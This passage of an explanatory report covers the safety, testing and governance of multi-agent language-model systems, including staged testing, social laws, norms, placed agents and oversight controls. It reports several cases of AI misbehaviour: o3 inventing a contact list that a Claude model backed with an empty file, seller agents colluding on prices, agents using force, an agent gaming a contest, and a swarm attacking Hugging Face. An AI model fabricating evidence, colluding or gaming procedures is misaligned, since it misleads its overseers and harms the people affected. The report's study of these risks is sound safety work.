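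Those tests sorted guesses into two categories, high and low. With three categories and a correction for steady trends, the plain and persona groups still showed pairwise synergy, but the theory-of-mind groups did not. When Riedl compared the groups with simulated agents that only follow the feedback, only the theory-of-mind groups passed. Riedl considers this second baseline stricter and attributes the theory-of-mind groups' earlier failure to sparse data. Changing the estimator can therefore reverse the ranking of the prompts.

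The link to performance is also weak. Neither synergy nor overlapping information alone predicted success, although groups with both did better. These results come from a single game, so the test cannot yet reliably certify a team. It does provide a measure that can give a negative result, which most claims of emergence among language models lack.

### Agents that are safe only when alone

Information that agents hold only jointly complicates safety testing. Suppose a company has two mail agents and two payment agents. Mail agent 1 marks urgent letters with code 1, and mail agent 2 marks them with code 2. Because of a programming error, payment agent 1 releases money without approval when it receives code 1, and payment agent 2 does so when it receives code 2. Each agent is harmless alone, because the mail agents cannot make payments and the payment agents receive no codes on their own.

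| | Payment agent 1 | Payment agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent 1 | Unsafe | Safe |
| Mail agent 2 | Safe | Unsafe |

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses agents like these to prove that no list of approved agents can allow every safe combination and exclude every unsafe one. The two safe pairs include all four agents, so all four would have to be on the list, which would then also approve the two unsafe pairs. A company could leave both payment agents off the list, but this would rule out safe combinations too. It could also test each payment agent in advance with every possible code, which is easy with two codes but impossible with messages in ordinary English.

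Testing the whole group avoids this problem but can take far too long. Franco and Gershenson imagine a row of agents, each so simple that a tester could check its complete table of responses in a fixed time. Each agent holds one symbol, passes it to its neighbours and works out a new symbol from theirs. Together, the agents can carry out the steps of a computer program. Checking whether any agent will ever take a forbidden action is therefore as hard as checking whether the program will reach a certain state. That task is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can do it with a modest amount of memory but may need exponential time. As with planning, this is a worst case, and many real groups may be easier to check.

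### Testing in stages

A tester who can neither prove that a group is safe nor check every possible run has to gather evidence gradually. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, propose four stages, each of which exposes the outside world to more risk than the last:

1. Simulation and probing: the agents face simplified problems of coordination and conflicting aims.
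2. Sandbox: they work under realistic constraints but remain fully isolated.
3. Pilot: they do real work on a small scale, with extra safety controls and more human supervision.
4. Full deployment: operators monitor for known failures and keep ways of discovering new ones.

If the results of two stages disagree, the tester should find out why before going further. Such a disagreement arose when the ten drones needed stronger alignment outdoors than in simulation.

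Simulations need many rounds, because an agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened to it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will be configured in use, since failures between agents often take time to develop and spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies to test for such failures even if each agent has passed its own evaluation.

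Simulations also need many repetitions. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 runs. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend provoking rare failures, for instance by cutting a communication channel or adding a faulty agent. They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. If the simulated rate is 0.5% and the factor is 4, a company would plan for a failure rate of 2%. The company sets the factor by judging how far it trusts the simulation.

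A pilot can make a group look more reliable than it is, because the extra supervisors may correct coordination problems that will return once they leave. Testing the whole group also assumes that one organisation controls all the agents, and no regulator could have put every trading program of 2010 into a sandbox. Test results can go out of date too, since a reworded prompt or a new tool can change how the agents behave together.

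## How the whole can be steered

A designer can try to correct a failure found in testing in six ways. They can change the agents' rules, the network between them, the store they share, or their incentives, place a few agents among them, or slow or stop the whole group. The cases include at least one success and one failure for each method.

| Where the designer acts | Where it worked | Where it failed | What it cost |
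|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' rules | Robots that followed the TERMES rules completed the requested structure | Assigning roles or a chief executive did not improve Anthropic's games | TERMES can build only some shapes, on a prepared site |
| Interaction network | Cursor's workers reported only to planners and made about 1,000 code changes an hour | Sellers that lost their private channel matched prices through a public list | Workers could not warn each other of problems |
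| Shared store | The Fermat teams used a common record to find open tasks and finished theorems | Twenty Cursor agents waited for one locked file and did the work of one to three | The store needs atomic claims and a way to reject bad entries |
| Incentives | Bankruptcy removed agents that bid more than their work earned in Economy of Minds | Sellers told to maximise profit agreed on minimum prices | Somebody has to measure what the work is worth |
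| Placed agents | A few informed agents guided a simulated flock | 225 committed agents had no lasting effect on a group that favoured "renewable energy" | An attacker can use the same method |
| Brake | Prices recovered after a five-second pause in 2010 | In August 2015, repeated pauses made it harder to price funds | A pause stops sound trades too |

A change at one point may achieve little if another point still allows the same behaviour, as the sellers' public price list did. It can also have side effects. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026), an essay by one of the researchers behind the naming-game experiments, gives an example from simulated markets run by language models. Small, harmless-looking changes to the agents' instructions altered how far prices rose.

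A shared store can spread errors as easily as results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work side by side. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked a Claude model to look up the list, the Claude model created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it for four days, although people kept telling them there was no list. Using different models did not prevent the error from spreading. Labelling the file with its creator and source might have helped.

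### Laws that every agent obeys

The TERMES robots avoid dead ends because their one-way map rules out certain moves before work starts. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed a general theory of such restrictions in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). A social law forbids certain actions in certain situations, and every agent obeys it.

Their main example is a group of robots that move around a grid, one square at a time, to destinations that keep changing. Two robots must never meet. A central controller could plan every route, or the robots could negotiate whenever they came close, but both take time and communication. One of Shoham and Tennenholtz's laws instead makes every robot move at every step along a single winding circuit. On a grid of four by four squares, the circuit runs in this order and then returns from 16 to 1:

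```
 4   3   2   1
 5   6   7  16
10   9   8  15
11  12  13  14
```

Robots that start on different squares cannot collide, because they all move at once and the distances between them along the circuit never change. They can still reach every destination, because the circuit visits every square, but the trip can be long. A robot going from square 7 to square 6 needs 15 moves instead of one, and on a 100 by 100 grid the same detour would take 9,999. Shoham and Tennenholtz also designed more elaborate laws that waste much less time when there are few robots for the size of the grid.

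A law can be too strict as well as too loose. A law that made every robot stand still would prevent all collisions, but no robot would get anywhere. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore have the designer list the states that agents must be able to travel between. A law is useful if an agent that obeys it can plan a way from any of these states to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

Finding a useful law is hard in general because the prohibitions affect one another. Forbidding a move that could cause a collision may also close another robot's only route. Even the small grid has 48 possible moves between neighbouring squares. If a law can allow or forbid each one, there are 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) possible laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method finds a useful law quickly in every case. Designers can still find one when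 the problem has a regular structure. For example, the winding circuit works on any square grid with an even number of rows.

The guarantee also depends on obedience. If one robot stops with a flat battery, the robot behind will run into it.

### Norms for agents that may disobey

When agents belong to different owners, nobody can be sure that they all follow the law. An electronic institution deals with this by placing software between the agents, which gives each one a role, such as buyer or seller, and specifies which messages that role may send at each stage. In the 1990s, Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and colleagues in Barcelona modelled an early one on a Spanish fish market. The auctioneer lowers the price until a buyer bids. If the buyer's credit does not cover the bid, the software fines the buyer and restarts the auction at a higher price.

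The software can simply block some actions, such as a seller's attempt to bid as a buyer. In the group food orders, blocking an order until the agent had read its messages prevented some of the mistakes. But a designer can block only what the software can recognise, and some rules need exceptions. A norm leaves the forbidden action possible and attaches a penalty to it. If breaking the norm gains an agent `g`, the chance of detection is `p` and the fine is `F`, breaking it does not pay on average when

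`p × F > g`

If an agent gains 10 by exceeding its quota and the institution catches one violation in five, the fine must be more than 50 to make violations unprofitable on average. Better monitoring allows smaller fines, but it costs money and may require access to private records.

Fines affect language models less directly than in this formula. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an agent faces no real consequences for breaking a rule and may return under a new identity. The institution therefore has to penalise an owner it can identify, who can then change or withdraw the agent.

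Limits are probably necessary in some cases. *Risks and Controls* cites GovSim, a simulation in which language models shared resources such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, they usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Human communities have sustained such resources with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with repeated offences. The same controls could plausibly work for agents, but they worked for humans partly because people cared about their standing and expected to meet again.

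### Placing agents that reward cooperation

A designer who cannot change a group's existing members may still be able to add new ones. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) calculated how many added agents would best promote cooperation (*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, PNAS).

In one model, ordinary individuals occupy a network in which everyone has `k` neighbours. In one version of the game, a cooperator gives up `c` to provide a neighbour with a benefit `b`, while a defector accepts benefits and gives nothing. From time to time an ordinary individual copies a neighbour, and is more likely to copy one that is doing well. Other agents are placed at random positions in the network and never change their behaviour. Neutral agents neither give nor take anything, while rewarding agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

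Without placed agents, cooperation does better than chance only if `b/c` is greater than `k`. If it is not, the minimum share of rewarding agents needed is

`p* = [(c/b) × k − 1] / (k − 1)`

In the paper's main example, 800 places each have four neighbours, the cost is 0.4 and the benefit is 1.4. The ratio `b/c` is 3.5, below 4, so cooperation needs help. According to the formulas, cooperators would make up about 42% of ordinary individuals in the long run without placed agents. The table gives the results with placed agents.

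| Placed agents | Share needed for a majority of cooperators | Best share | Cooperators at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | About 48% | About 56% |
| Rewarding | 5% | About 41% | About 78% |

Even neutral agents help cooperation, because they take up places that ordinary neighbours would otherwise fill, leaving defectors with fewer cooperators to exploit. Agents that give rewards also make cooperation more profitable.

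Too many placed agents undo this benefit. Cooperation spreads when individuals compare their neighbours and copy the more successful ones. An individual with only one ordinary neighbour cannot make this comparison, so it copies that neighbour even if the neighbour is doing badly. The placed agents also separate cooperators who would otherwise form clusters. As the share of placed agents approaches 100%, the proportion of cooperators among the remaining individuals returns to 50%, the level expected by chance.

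Simulations agreed well with the formulas until placed agents outnumbered ordinary individuals. The formulas assume that success only slightly affects whom people copy, that individuals rarely change strategy at random, and that nobody copies the placed agents. Fu and colleagues also tried language models as the placed agents in simulated networks where some individuals had more neighbours than others, and again found a minimum and a best share. They did not test any of this on people.

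The best shares of placed agents are much larger than the small share of committed agents that can change the name a group uses. Members of a group that has switched to a new name have no reason to go back, but in this game an individual can always gain by defecting, so the placed agents have to keep countering that temptation. An operator would also have to pay for hundreds of placed agents in a network of 800, and might reasonably settle for a smaller share that gives most of the benefit.

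### One authority, several, or none

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Australia's Gradient Institute wrote for the federal government in August 2026, sorts systems by who has the power to change them. It lists possible controls for each kind but does not prescribe any, because the right choice depends on how serious a failure would be.

An organisation that governs all the agents can change anything in the system. One of the most useful controls is to make agents pass work to each other in forms instead of free text. In the report's example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes on the request in a sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office, so it books business class from the wrong airport. A form with blank fields for the departure airport and cabin class would have made the booking agent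 ask for those details.

The organisation can also narrow an agent's permissions each time it delegates a task and check them again just before an important action. Shutting down a lead agent should also shut down its helpers, with a time limit to stop any that keep running. When agents vote, they can answer before seeing each other's choices. The organisation can test whether human reviewers are still paying attention by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

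Several problems in steering groups of agents remain unsolved. No good standards exist for testing whole groups under realistic conditions, and risk assessors cannot easily approve an agent whose possible actions nobody can list. Training may gradually make agents' reasoning unreadable to people. Companies also rarely publish the less dramatic failures they find, so others cannot learn from them.

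When several organisations take part under a shared agreement, each controls only its own agents, which may interpret the same message differently even if they use a common form. For example, a buyer might order 18 units of coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026, meaning 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The agreement has to define such terms, and it can also require joint tests and specify who settles disputes. The shared system can enforce quotas, delay transactions so that people have time to cancel them, and keep signed records that investigators can combine after a failure.

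Limits on using a shared resource have to apply to everyone, because a company that restrains only its own agents leaves more for its competitors. The main unsolved problems are that different suppliers use incompatible standards and that independent companies lack places to test their agents together.

Agents on the open internet may have no common authority. An organisation can give its agents narrow tasks and few tools, or it can rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The infrastructure for these standards is still immature, so the safest policy is to treat every other agent as untrusted. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, so a thousand favourable reviews from such agents might all come from one person.

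Nobody can yet issue trusted identities to all agents on the internet or stop a failure spreading across many platforms. Exchanges can pause trading because they run the market, but pausing agents across platforms would need many operators to act together. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other people's agents.

The classification is useful because it identifies who could act, but a system can change category without its owner noticing. A company may still think it controls a whole customer-service system after a customer has sent an agent to use it. Many of the controls for separate organisations have also had little practical use. The institute consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents into larger systems.

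### Better agents or better institutions?

Much of this machinery would be unnecessary if more capable agents coordinated well by themselves, and there is some evidence that they do. In Anthropic's tests, newer models were generally better than older ones at reaching truces, detecting lies and merging their work.

Some failures come from the individual agents. A commenter in the online discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* makes this argument about a swarm of agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The commenter says each agent cared more about its goal than about the law or the damage, so the first task is to align individual agents with human wishes. The comment offers no evidence about the agents' motives, but its general point is sound. Baronchelli recalls two Amazon booksellers whose programs set prices by tracking each other, until the price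 of a biology book passed $23 million. A maximum price in either program would have prevented this without any new institution.

Anthropic concludes that making individual agents intelligent or aligned does not ensure that they coordinate well, since even its Mythos agents often used force before agreeing a truce. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which covers only a few Claude models and includes some kinds of coordination that improved with ability. A better reason not to rely on improving individual agents is that it cannot remove a conflict between their owners. Sellers that cooperate better can keep prices higher, and an agent that negotiates better may get more for its owner at someone else's expense.

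Baronchelli describes a case from Project Deal, a market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, where agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Some runs randomly assigned each person a stronger or weaker model. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger one did, so they were unlikely to complain or ask for a better agent.

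Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, use an imaginary fleet of 100 fishing boats to argue for institutions. After a radio warning of whales, 90 boats turn back, while the other ten carry on and return with a full catch. If nothing happens to the ten, fewer boats may turn back next time. Fining them would protect the other 90 boats as well as the whales. Similarly, owners of well-behaved agents might relax the rules if their agents lost business to less scrupulous ones.

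Baronchelli agrees that agents need institutions but would divide power among several bodies, as financial markets do, instead of giving it all to one authority. Somebody harmed by the combined effect of many agents should be able to reach an institution that can remedy the harm. This would be hard to arrange when the agents operate in different countries.

The strongest objection to relying on institutions is that almost nobody has tested them on language-model agents. Anthropic, for example, reports no test of the forum it suggested for the overloaded job queue. Agents can also exploit a procedure that looks fair, as the Rust agent tried to do in the speed contest. Institutions work better if the agents are inclined to respect them, and Bariach and Law accept that training safe agents remains essential.

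Which approach deserves more effort depends largely on who owns the agents. A company that runs all of them can try a better model or clearer instructions first, since its agents should have no reason to work against each other. When the owners compete, better agents may only compete more effectively, so the case for common rules is much stronger. Those rules will need retesting as models change, because an instruction that helps one model's teams can hurt another's, as happened with the shared code repository.
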